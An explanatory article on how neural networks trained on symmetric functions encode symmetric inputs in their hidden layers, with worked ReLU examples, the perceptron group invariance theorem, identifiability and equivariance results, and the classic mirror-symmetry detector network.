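# How neural networks trained on symmetric functions represent symmetric inputs internally

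## What a symmetric function is and what can happen to it inside a network

A symmetric function, also called an invariant function, gives the same output when its input changes in some particular way. Addition is an example, since 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 both make 4. Many of the functions people train neural networks to compute are also symmetric. A photograph of a cat and its mirror image should get the same label, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces.

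A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. All the worked examples below use a common one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A weighted sum and its ReLU together form a unit, and the unit's output for a given input is its activation. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the list of activations in a hidden layer is the network's hidden representation of the input.

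Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the answers in a set of examples. It usually doesn't directly constrain the hidden activations, so a network that gives the same answer for (3, 1) and (1, 3) might have the same hidden activations for both, or quite different ones.

### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

The transformations that leave a symmetric function's output unchanged form a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a regular triangle. Three rotations and three reflections map the triangle onto itself, and doing any two of these in succession has the same effect as one of the six. Swapping two numbers gives a group with only two members, "swap" and "leave alone". Left-right mirroring of images also gives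 a two-member group, while the rotations of a molecule in space form an infinite group.

The orbit of an input is everything the group can turn it into. If the group swaps two numbers, the orbit of (3, 1) contains (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the orbit of (2, 2) contains only (2, 2). If the group rotates molecules, the orbit of a molecule contains all its orientations. A function is symmetric exactly when it is constant on each orbit.

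*Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) defines invariance, in slightly simplified notation, as f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g and every input x. Equivariance is the looser condition f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the output transforms with the input. A network that outlines the cat in a photograph should be equivariant, because mirroring the photograph should mirror the outline.

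Both conditions apply to a hidden layer as well as to a whole network. If h(x) is the list of hidden activations for input x, the representation is invariant when h(g·x) = h(x). It is equivariant when a rule, such as a reshuffling of the units, turns h(x) into h(g·x). The rule may depend on the transformation g but must be the same for every input. Otherwise every representation would count as equivariant, because a separate rule could be chosen to fit each input.

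### The absolute difference, worked by hand

Take the function f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, the distance between two numbers. A network with two hidden units computes it exactly:

- first hidden unit: ReLU(x1 − x2)
- second hidden unit: ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output: the sum of the two

The hidden activations are (2, 0) for the input (3, 1) and (0, 2) for (1, 3), and the output is 2 for both. Researchers often compare two lists of activations by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here the sum is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2, so the similarity is 0, which on its own would suggest that the hidden layer's responses to the two inputs have nothing in common.

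Swapping the inputs makes the two units exchange activations, whatever the input values. Units related in this way are paired units, and the hidden layer that contains them is equivariant. The output layer gives both units the same weight, so swapping the inputs does not change the output. If the output weights were 1 and 2, the units would still be paired, but the network would produce 2 for (3, 1) and 4 for (1, 3). An invariant output needs both the pairing and the equal weights. Bökman and Kahl (2023) derive this pattern of hidden weights in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, as one case in a proof about ReLU networks with two inputs and two hidden units.

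Pairing uses up units, so a small network can do better on a symmetric task by ignoring the symmetry. Bökman and Kahl also consider the absolute value |x|, which two units compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With only one hidden unit, a network whose layers all respect the change of sign can only output zero. The network ReLU(x), which ignores the symmetry, is right for positive inputs and wrong for negative ones, so on data spread evenly around zero its average error is half that of the network that outputs zero.

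Addition needs no pairing. For positive inputs, a network can compute the sum with a single hidden unit, ReLU(x1 + x2), whose activation is 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3). The output layer only has to copy that value. The representation is the same for either input order from the first layer on.

The absolute difference cannot be computed the same way with a single hidden layer of this kind. A unit that forms the sum a·x1 + b·x2 + c responds identically to both orders of every pair only if a = b, so a layer made entirely of such units depends only on x1 + x2. The pairs (3, 1) and (2, 2) both sum to 4, but their absolute differences are 2 and 0. Some hidden units must therefore respond to the order of the inputs, and the output layer must remove that dependence. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic Symmetries and Invariant Neural Networks*, note more generally that invariance is often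 too strong a constraint for hidden layers, and that activations which transform predictably are preferable.

### A lookup table has paired units too

It would be convenient if paired units proved that a network had found a rule. They do not, and a lookup table shows why.

Suppose a network's inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 9 in one-hot form, with ten entries for each number, a 1 marking its value and 0 everywhere else. Some of the small networks in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) take pairs in this form. Suppose also that the hidden layer has 100 units, one for each ordered pair. The unit for (3, 1) adds the entry for "first number is 3" to the entry for "second number is 1", subtracts 1, and applies the ReLU. Its activation is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, and its output weight is the stored answer, 2.

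This network gets |x1 − x2| right on all 100 pairs by memorising them, without subtracting one number from the other. When the input changes from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the unit for (3, 1) switches off and the unit for (1, 3) switches on. The layer has 45 pairs of units that swap in this way, plus ten units for doubles such as (2, 2) that stay as they are. The layer is still exactly equivariant, and the cosine similarity between the two orders is 0, as in the two-unit network.

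The same hidden layer would also work for x1 − x2, which is not symmetric, or for a hundred random answers. Only the output weights would change, and the two weights in each pair are equal when the stored answers are symmetric.

An incomplete table is easier to detect. If the training examples included (3, 1) but not (1, 3), the table has no unit for (1, 3), so every activation is 0 for that input and the output is 0 instead of 2. The two-unit network has no such gaps, so tests on withheld inputs can distinguish it from an incomplete table. They can't distinguish it from a complete table, because no inputs are left to withhold. Kvinge and colleagues give a related warning about checking whether a model answers (a, b) and (b, a) alike, since any model with perfect accuracy passes, even a lookup table.

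### Unchanged, orderly or unruly

The hidden activations for two inputs in the same orbit can be identical, as in the network for addition. They can differ by a consistent rule, and a later layer then removes the difference, as in the absolute-difference network and the complete table. Or they can differ with no rule connecting them.

Bökman and Kahl give a small example of a symmetric network whose hidden activation follows no fixed rule when the inputs are swapped. The network has one hidden unit, ReLU(x1), with an output weight of zero, so its output is always 0 and therefore symmetric. Swapping (3, 1) changes the hidden activation from 3 to 1, while swapping (3, 5) changes it from 3 to 5, and no fixed rule turns 3 into both. The example is degenerate, and setting the unit's input weights to zero repairs it. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti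 and colleagues, 2026) proves that a repair of this kind exists for a broad class of networks, under an assumption about how far a network's function determines its weights.

Different layers of one network may also show different possibilities. In the image classifiers measured in *SEIS* (2026), equivariance fell and invariance rose toward the deeper layers, which is consistent with an orderly change that the network removes as the input passes through it.

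*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network that looks closer to the unruly case. The paper studies small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so plotting one hidden unit's activation at every position also gives a picture. Users of the website Picbreeder bred one of the networks, which draws a nearly symmetric skull, by repeatedly choosing among mutated images.

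Kumar and colleagues then took the same architecture with fresh random weights and trained it to copy the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The trained network's output looks identical to the original. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. In the trained network, the hidden pictures form a disorganised patchwork, and symmetry seems absent until the output layer. Changing a single weight usually left the bred network's skull symmetric but almost always made the trained network's skull asymmetric.

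This is good evidence that the copy does not store the symmetry once and reuse it, but weaker evidence that no rule connects the two halves of the face. A unit from a mirrored pair also looks lopsided when plotted alone, and changing one weight in the two-unit network above breaks its symmetry too. The better evidence for real disorder is that many of the copy's hidden pictures contain fine, arbitrary patterns that hardly resemble a skull.

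Output accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the network's final outputs. The two-unit network and the 100-unit table agree on every pair of digits, and the two skulls look the same. Even when outputs are perfectly consistent, their symmetry may come from the data. Bökman and Kahl imagine a set of images in which every shape appears alongside its mirrored copy. A detector for one orientation of the shape then responds equally to each image and its reflection, but it would not do so for an image that contained the shape only once.

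### Symmetry of the data and symmetry of the weights

Neural networks also have symmetries in their weights, which are separate from any symmetry in their inputs. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. More generally, a network W2·ReLU(W1·x) computes the same function when a permutation P turns W1 into P·W1 and W2 into W2·P⁻¹. In ReLU networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten also leaves the function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues survey many such weight symmetries.

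Relabelling hidden units changes the network rather than the input, but it can produce the same activations as swapping the inputs. For example, relabelling the units of the absolute-difference network changes its activations for (3, 1) to (0, 2), which the original network gives for (1, 3). Relabelling leaves the output unchanged in every network of this kind, even one without data symmetry, such as 3·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), which outputs 10 for (3, 1) and 6 for (1, 3). In a network with paired units, swapping the inputs has the same effect on the activations as relabelling the units.

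A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 possible orderings, so comparing two separately trained networks unit by unit is meaningless until someone has matched their units. Comparing the activations for two inputs within one network needs no matching. Relabelling the units doesn't change the cosine similarity, because it reorders both activation vectors in the same way.

Cosine similarity can still mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four ReLU units that encode a direction. Each unit responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If they are north, east, south and west, then north and east inputs activate different units and their similarity is 0. If all four preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, north and east each activate two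 units, one of which they share, and their similarity is 0.5. Both codes work equally well for any task that treats all directions alike, provided the next layer adjusts to match. A difference between 0 and 0.5 can therefore result solely from which preferred directions the units happened to learn.

### Teaching a symmetry and building it in

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples. For an invariant target the label stays the same, so a mirrored image of a cat is still labelled as a cat, and (1, 3) is added with the same answer as (3, 1). Augmentation leaves the architecture unchanged and does not rule out asymmetric solutions, so the trained network is usually only approximately symmetric. Theory lags behind practice because analysing augmentation requires control over how training unfolds, as Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) point out in *Equivariance and Augmentation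 for Bayesian Neural Networks*. One exact result is that an infinite ensemble, which averages the outputs of infinitely many networks, is exactly equivariant when trained on fully augmented data, even though a single network need not be.

The alternative is an architecture that cannot break the symmetry. Bloem-Reddy and Teh trace interest in the idea back to Minsky and Papert's work on single-layer networks. The most familiar case is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so that shifting the image shifts the activations. For a list whose order should not matter, a network can apply one function to each entry, add up the results, and compute its output from the total. The absolute difference of two numbers can be computed this way from their sum and the sum of their squares. For both (3, 1) and (1, 3), these sums are 4 and 10, and the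 absolute difference is the square root of 2 × 10 − 4², which is 2. Because the sums do not depend on order, the same function that needed paired units above now has an invariant hidden representation.

Researchers still disagree about whether augmentation or built-in symmetry works better. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites one study in which large, heavily augmented models matched equivariant ones at classifying spherical images, and another in which equivariant models did better at every compute budget tested. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network that used augmentation only during training missed a target that a network with built-in symmetry reached. Averaging the augmented network's outputs over each input's orbit at test time closed the gap. This averaging makes the final output exactly invariant whatever the weights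 are, so it doesn't constrain the hidden layers. For example, a network that runs separately on (3, 1) and (1, 3) and averages the two results can have any hidden activations in either run.

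## What theory says about hidden layers when the output is invariant

Mathematicians have proved that, under suitable conditions, a symmetric output imposes a pattern on a network's weights, but the symmetry alone does not determine what a hidden layer does. The earliest such result is about perceptrons, simple ancestors of today's networks.

### The group invariance theorem

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert analysed machines that decide whether a figure has some property by combining the results of many small tests. The figure is a set of n points, each active (1) or inactive (0). Each test, called a partial predicate, depends on some of the points and returns 1 or 0. The machine, called a perceptron, outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum of these results exceeds a threshold. The partial predicates correspond to hidden units, but they stay fixed while training adjusts the weights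 and the threshold.

Suppose a perceptron's output stays the same when any element of a finite group rearranges the input points, and each such rearrangement turns every partial predicate in the perceptron's set into a predicate in the set. Then, by the group invariance theorem, a perceptron with the same predicates can produce the same output with equal weights on any two predicates that the group turns into each other.

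The proof averages S(g·X) over all transformations g in the group, where S(X) is the weighted sum on the figure X. Because the output is invariant, the sums S(g·X) all lie on the same side of the threshold, and so does their average. The average is again a weighted sum of the same predicates, so it defines a perceptron with the same output. Each predicate's new weight is the mean of the old weights across its orbit, so the weights within an orbit are equal.

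For example, the rule x1 + 3·x2 > 0.5 is true exactly when at least one of the two points is active. Swapping the points gives 3·x1 + x2 > 0.5, which is true in the same cases. Averaging the two rules gives 2·x1 + 2·x2 > 0.5, which has equal weights. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a modern account of the book's mathematics, shortens the proof by averaging each predicate separately. That version fails as written because x1 does not equal the average of x1 and x2; the averaging has to apply to the whole sum.

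The theorem guarantees that a symmetric perceptron exists, but the original perceptron can keep unequal weights. The weights 1 and 3 already gave the correct output, so training did not need to make them equal. The averaging also requires a finite group. Minsky and Papert offered an extension to infinite groups, but Liu gives a counterexample to their proof.

### Why parity needs a test that depends on every point

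Parity is 1 when an odd number of points are active and 0 otherwise. Rearranging the points never changes it, so the theorem applies with the group of all rearrangements.

Any partial predicate that depends on k points equals a weighted sum of products of at most k inputs. "Exactly one of x1 and x2 is active", for instance, equals x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. The theorem lets all products of j inputs share one weight, b_j. When t points are active, the number of these products that equal 1 is C(t, j) = t(t − 1)…(t − j + 1)/j!, the number of ways to choose j things from t. The perceptron's sum therefore depends only on t:

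f(t) = b_0 + b_1·C(t, 1) + b_2·C(t, 2) + … + b_k·C(t, k)

This is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. To compute parity for t from 0 to n, it must be above the threshold when t is odd and at or below it when t is even. If we raise the threshold slightly to rule out ties, the polynomial crosses it at least n times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k must be at least n, which means some partial predicate must depend on every point. With two points, the polynomial is 2t − t², which equals 0, 1 and 0 at t = 0, 1 and 2.

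The weights also become large. If the sum must be at least 1 for odd counts and at most 0 for even ones, the product of all n inputs needs a weight of size at least 2^(n−1), which exceeds a million for 21 points. Averaging never increases the largest weight, so an asymmetric parity perceptron built from the same products must have a largest weight at least as big. For some other predicates, the weights must grow even faster. In a passage that Liu quotes, Minsky and Papert doubted that a machine abstracts anything if storing its weights takes more memory than listing all the figures.

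Ordinary ReLU networks, whose hidden units usually take every input, can compute parity. For two binary inputs, parity equals ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and both hidden units are invariant because they depend only on the sum of the inputs.

### When a function determines its weights

Minsky and Papert could average the output weights because the sum is linear in them and the predicates stay fixed. Averaging the hidden weights of a modern network generally changes the function it computes. Shahverdi and colleagues instead use identifiability, which means that a network's function determines its weights, up to relabelling that leaves the function unchanged.

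Their theorem applies to several architectures, the simplest of which is the multilayer perceptron. Each of its layers computes σ(W·h + b) from the previous layer's activations h, where σ is an activation function such as ReLU, except that the last layer omits σ. The harmless changes are reordering the units and, depending on σ, rescaling their activations or flipping their signs. These are weight symmetries like those described earlier, and the next layer can undo them. A set of weights is identifiable if, for every other set that computes the same function on all possible inputs, exactly one combination of these changes turns one set into the other.

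Networks with spare units fail this test because a unit that contributes nothing can have any incoming weights. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore use weak identifiability. Roughly, this means that the weights can be obtained from a smaller identifiable network by adding duplicate or inactive units, where the inactive units have zero incoming and outgoing weights.

The theorem for multilayer perceptrons applies when a group acts linearly on the inputs and outputs, the network's function is equivariant, and its weights are weakly identifiable. Under these conditions, the group also acts on each hidden layer, and every layer is equivariant under these actions. An invariant output is the special case in which the group leaves the output unchanged.

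The idea of the proof is clearest with one hidden layer and no biases, where f(x) = W2·σ(W1·x). Pick a transformation g and replace the weights W1 by W1·g. The new network computes f(g·x), which equals f(x) because the output is invariant. The two networks compute the same function, so by identifiability their weights can differ only by a relabelling P of the hidden units:

- W1·g = P·W1
- W2 = W2·P⁻¹

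If the relabelling only reorders units, applying σ to the first equation gives h(g·x) = P·h(x), so transforming the input reorders the hidden activations in the same way for every input. By the second equation, this reordering leaves the output weights unchanged, so paired units have equal output weights.

The relabellings must also combine in the same way as the transformations. Applying g′ and then g relabels the layer by P(g)·P(g′), while applying the single transformation gg′ relabels it by P(gg′). By identifiability, each transformation has only one relabelling, so P(g)·P(g′) = P(gg′). In a deeper network, the same comparison gives one relabelling per hidden layer for each transformation.

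Swapping the inputs can relabel the hidden units and also flip their signs. This happens in a small network with hidden units tanh(x1 − x2 + 1) and tanh(x1 − x2 − 1), whose output is the first unit minus the second. The activation function tanh is an S-shaped curve with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For (3, 1) the activations are about (0.995, 0.762), and for (1, 3) they are about (−0.762, −0.995). The swap exchanges the two activations and reverses their signs, so the output is about 0.233 in both cases. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations is about −0.97, even though the layer is exactly equivariant and the output exactly invariant.

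Earlier work had established identifiability for several activation functions, and the theorem applies to those immediately:

| Activation function | Changes to a hidden layer that the next layer can undo | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | Reordering, sign flips | Proved |
| A broad family of sigmoid-like functions | Reordering | Proved |
| Powers t^m, with m large relative to the layer widths | Reordering, rescaling by any nonzero number | Proved |
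| Linear, with hidden layers of equal width | Any invertible linear map | Proved |
| ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling, possibly more in special cases | Partial results for deep networks |

Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that for a broad class of activation functions, every function a multilayer perceptron can compute has at least one weakly identifiable set of weights. If so, every equivariant multilayer perceptron with such an activation function can be rewritten so that each layer is equivariant, without changing the network's function or size.

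### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not cover inactive units with nonzero incoming weights. An example is the earlier counterexample from Bökman and Kahl, a hidden unit with an output weight of zero. Shahverdi and colleagues give a version with a non-constant output, in which one unit takes x1 + x2 and has output weight −2, while another takes 2·x1 + 3·x2 and has output weight zero. The same repair works here. In practice, anyone who measures a whole hidden layer may record asymmetries in units that never influence the output. Bökman and Kahl also point out that trained ReLU networks often contain dead units, whose activation is always zero, and that these could complicate a search for symmetry.

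The theorem also requires invariance on every possible input, which training on examples does not provide. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of telling whether two inputs have opposite signs. The only inputs were the four combinations of −1 and +1. Of the 296 networks that reached a near-zero error, all fell into six clusters, and the formulas for a typical member of each cluster show what swapping the inputs does to the hidden units:

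- In three clusters, with 156 networks, both units depend only on x1 + x2, so the swap changes nothing.
- In one cluster, with 83 networks, the units are proportional to ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and the swap exchanges them.
- In two clusters, with 57 networks, the swap follows no such rule. In one of these, the typical activations are (1.41, 2.83) for the input (−1, 1) and (0, 0) for (1, −1).

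No reordering or rescaling turns (0, 0) into (1.41, 2.83). This is consistent with the theorem, because that typical network's outputs are symmetric only on the training points. For example, it outputs 2.12 for (−2, 2) but 0.71 for (2, −2). Training on the same four examples with the same method led to invariant layers, paired units or lopsided layers, depending on the random starting weights.

The theorem is also restricted to certain architectures. Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Switching off the bypassed layer then makes the network shallower in effect, which creates dependencies between layers that the theorem does not cover. Identifiability is known only for a simplified version of attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. This version has a single attention head and no softmax.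 The proof also fails for Deep Sets, an architecture for unordered lists, because that architecture's constrained layers cannot absorb an arbitrary linear transformation of the input into their weights.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine which action appears in a hidden layer. The action could leave every unit unchanged or swap units in pairs. The theorem also does not explain how training arrives at an equivariant solution. Bökman and Kahl, and later Shahverdi and colleagues, therefore looked for such structure in trained image networks. A later section covers their results.

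### Why ReLU allows only scaled permutations

Layerwise equivariance is informative because the rule connecting h(x) and h(g·x) must be linear and compatible with the activation function. If the rule could be any function, the theorem would mean little. Any hidden layer that preserves all the information in its input would have such a rule, however disorganised its units are, because one can recover x from h(x), transform it, and compute h(g·x). Bökman and Kahl make a similar point about abstract actions on hidden layers, which they consider of little practical use.

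For ReLU, compatibility means that a linear change A before the activation function has the same effect as some linear change B after it, so that ReLU(A·z) = B·ReLU(z) for all z. Bökman and Kahl give a short proof that A and B must then be the same scaled permutation, which reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Both matrices are invertible by assumption, and the proof has three steps:

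1. Let z have −1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(A·z) must be zero too. This rules out negative entries in the corresponding column of A, and the same holds for every column.
2. Let z have +1 in that position instead. Since A has no negative entries, ReLU leaves A·z unchanged, so the corresponding columns of A and B are equal.
3. Suppose some row of A had two positive entries, p and q. Put q in the position that p multiplies and −p in the position that q multiplies. The two terms cancel on the left-hand side and give 0. On the right-hand side, ReLU removes the −p first, and the result is p·q, which is positive. This is a contradiction, so each row has exactly one positive entry.

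With ReLU, the rule cannot mix units. For example, if z1 = 1 and z2 = −1, then ReLU(z1 + z2) is 0 but ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is 1.

Very few such rules are possible for continuous symmetries, because a tiny rotation cannot gradually turn one hidden unit into another if it can only exchange them or leave them in place. A finite ReLU network that takes raw spatial coordinates can learn full rotational invariance only approximately, unless its output is constant. Its function consists of finitely many linear pieces, and a linear piece that depends only on distance from the origin must be constant.

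ReLU networks also have a way around the activation function. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two units can pass a linear quantity through a layer unchanged. Let a = 3·x1 + x2 and b = 2·x1, and consider this four-unit network:

ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) − ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b)

The network's output is a − b = x1 + x2, which is symmetric for all inputs. Swapping the inputs turns the unit ReLU(3·x1 + x2) into ReLU(x1 + 3·x2), which is not a multiple of any unit in the layer, so no scaled permutation can describe the change, even though every unit has a nonzero output weight. A simpler network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), computes the same function with two invariant units. This freedom to compute the same function with different units is one reason identifiability is hard to prove for deep ReLU networks.

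Bökman and Kahl avoid the difficulty by restricting the network to one hidden layer, no biases and a square, invertible matrix of incoming weights. They prove that if the output of such a network is invariant and its output weights are all nonzero, the hidden layer must be equivariant. Once the units are rescaled so that every output weight is +1 or −1, the group only reorders units that have the same output weight.

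### All the invariant ReLU networks with one hidden layer

Writing the linear part separately handles the bypass in networks with one hidden layer. Agrawal and Ostrowski used this approach in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) to classify the networks that are invariant under a finite group of rotations, reflections or permutations.

Because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias changes the function only by a linear term. Agrawal and Ostrowski therefore merge units whose incoming weights and biases are positive or negative multiples of each other, and combine the leftover linear terms into one. The resulting description is unique up to the order and signs of the units, so if the function is invariant, transforming the input can only reorder the units and flip some of their signs. For example, the absolute difference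 |x1 − x2| becomes 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2), which has one ReLU unit, and swapping the inputs flips that unit's sign. In the usual form with two hidden units, the swap exchanges the units without flipping any signs.

Every invariant network in the classification is a sum of irreducible ones, in which the group can carry any unit to any other, up to sign. For example, if six inputs are arranged in a ring and the function doesn't change when every value moves one place around, there are six irreducible designs. Four have no sign flips and use six, three, two and one hidden units. The other two have sign flips. The smaller has a single unit with weights 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, so moving the inputs one place flips the sign of every weight. The larger has three units, and moving the inputs three places flips the sign of every weight in each unit. Agrawal and Ostrowski believe that no earlier work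 had explicitly identified designs with sign flips. These designs are not rare. For one group of eight permutations of four inputs, they found seven designs with sign flips and five without.

The classification also limits which layer sizes suit a symmetry. For functions on the plane that do not change under 60-degree rotations, hidden units come in groups of three or six, and a leftover linear term requires two more. A layer with 4, 7 or 10 units can be exactly invariant only if some of them are redundant. Agrawal and Ostrowski conjecture that such mismatches make it harder for an ordinary network to discover a symmetry, but they did not test this.

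### Invariance and the Fourier transform

The results so far concern how hidden units relate to one another. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under stronger conditions, invariance also determines the weights inside each unit. These weights form the group's Fourier transform, which splits an input into the basic patterns of change called irreducible representations, or irreps.

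For the group that swaps two numbers, the Fourier transform consists of the sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2. The swap leaves the sum unchanged and flips the sign of the difference. For the group that moves d values around a ring, the Fourier transform splits the input into waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the ring, and moving the input shifts the phase of each wave.

Suppose a hidden unit computes |w·x|², where the weights w are complex numbers, and its output does not change when the input shifts around the ring's d positions. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the originals. For this kind of unit, two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by a phase, a complex factor of size 1. Each weight is therefore a fixed phase times its neighbour. After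 d steps the weights return to where they started, so the phase raised to the power d must equal 1, and the weights form a wave with a whole number of cycles around the ring.

With four values, one such wave is (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1. The input (1, 2, 0, 0) gives w·x = 1 + 2i, and the moved input (0, 1, 2, 0) gives −2 + i. The squared size is 5 in both cases.

The general theorem covers any finite group, including groups where the order of transformations matters. Some irreps of those groups are matrices, so a unit's weights can be matrices too. For example, the six symmetries of a triangle have two one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep. The theorem relies mainly on two conditions. The first, a form of identifiability, is that weights of equal size that compute the same function may differ only by a phase or its matrix equivalent. The second is that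 the weights of different units must be orthogonal, which is needed to recover the complete Fourier transform and not just one irrep per unit. In a deep network, the result applies only to the first layer, which must have complex weights, and the later layers must satisfy further technical conditions.

The complete Fourier transform contains enough information to reconstruct the group. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks to give the same output for pairs of inputs related by an unknown transformation. They then used the weights to recover the correct multiplication table, which lists the result of combining any two transformations, for three groups with six or eight members. The method usually worked even with moderate noise in the data. But the experiment was a favourable case, because the training objective also pushed the weights towards orthogonality and the architecture already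 used units of the right dimensions.

The theorem as it stands does not fit ordinary networks, which have real weights, or image networks, which usually learn localised patterns instead of waves that span the whole input. It may help explain the Fourier features that researchers have found in networks trained on modular addition, which a later section describes, but it does not prove that training must produce them.

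### The same function with a different geometry

Researchers often summarise a hidden layer by its representational similarity matrix, which records how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues measure similarity with the inner product, which is cosine similarity without the division by length. They show that ReLU networks computing the same function on all inputs can have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, and that networks computing different functions can have highly correlated ones.

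Their examples start from the XOR networks and add hidden units. Three operations change the similarity matrix without changing the function:

- adding units that have zero output weight or cancel one another
- duplicating a unit and dividing its output weight among the copies
- scaling up a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its output weight to match

In a wide enough layer, these operations can bring the correlation with any chosen reference matrix as close to 1 or −1 as desired, provided that no probe input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). For ten such inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough, whatever function the network computes.

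This result is compatible with the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues because the two constrain different things. Take the two-unit network for |x1 − x2| and add a third unit, ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2), with an output weight of zero. The activations become (2, 0, 40) for (3, 1) and (0, 2, 40) for (1, 3). Swapping the inputs still exchanges the first two units and leaves the third unchanged, so the layer remains equivariant, but the cosine similarity between the two activation vectors rises from 0 to 0.998. Layerwise equivariance determines the rule that turns one set of activations into the other, but not how much of the layer's activity that rule changes.

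Equivariance constrains the similarity matrix in one way. When a transformation g only reorders hidden units, the hidden representations of x and y have the same inner product as those of g·x and g·y. Equivariance does not determine how similar the representations of x and g·x are.

All three operations also preserve some features of the layer. In a tanh network, every unit of the smallest equivalent network reappears in each wider version, up to scaling and sign. In a ReLU network, each boundary where the function bends must still belong to at least one unit. These units compute the function, and the variation in similarity comes from how strongly they are weighted and which other units are in the layer.

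Preferring small weights can remove much of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the equivalent networks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights and biases have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width. All six types of XOR network and the absolute difference meet these conditions. Minimising the sum in the example above removes the third unit and brings the similarity between (3, 1) and (1, 3) back to 0. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and does not show that ordinary training finds the smallest weights.

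## Small networks whose hidden units can be read by hand

In the 1980s, networks were often small enough for researchers to print every weight, so a reader can work out what each hidden unit does. The best-known example is a network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained to detect mirror symmetry in strings of six binary digits. They trained it with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much each weight contributes to the error, and their short paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made the method famous.

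### The mirror-symmetry detector

The network should output 1 if the string is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, and 0 otherwise. It has six inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit adds a bias to its weighted sum and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is close to 0 for very negative numbers, 0.5 at zero and close to 1 for large positive ones. Training started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible strings. It ended with these incoming weights:

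| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Unit 2 | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Within each row, mirrored positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign. Unit 1's weighted sum is therefore

14.2·(x1 − x6) − 3.6·(x2 − x5) + 7.2·(x3 − x4)

In a palindrome every bracket is zero, so each hidden unit's sum is zero and its negative bias keeps it off. The output unit has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit. It stays on when both hidden units are off, but one fully active hidden unit lowers its input to −2.4 and turns it off.

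Opposite signs alone would not be enough. With weights 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, the non-palindrome 100010 also gives a sum of zero, because the mismatch in one pair cancels the mismatch in another. The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are close to the ratio 1:2:4. Mismatches cannot cancel with this ratio, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. The sizes 1, 2 and 4 are the smallest that keep the sum for every non-palindrome at least 1 away from zero.

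Here are the sums, before the bias, for a palindrome, a non-palindrome and the same non-palindrome reversed:

| String | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0 | −14.2 − 7.1 + 7.1 + 14.2 = 0 |
| 100101 | 14.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = −7.2 | −14.2 + 7.1 + 14.2 = 7.1 |
| 101001 | 14.2 + 7.2 − 14.2 = 7.2 | −14.2 − 7.1 + 14.2 = −7.1 |

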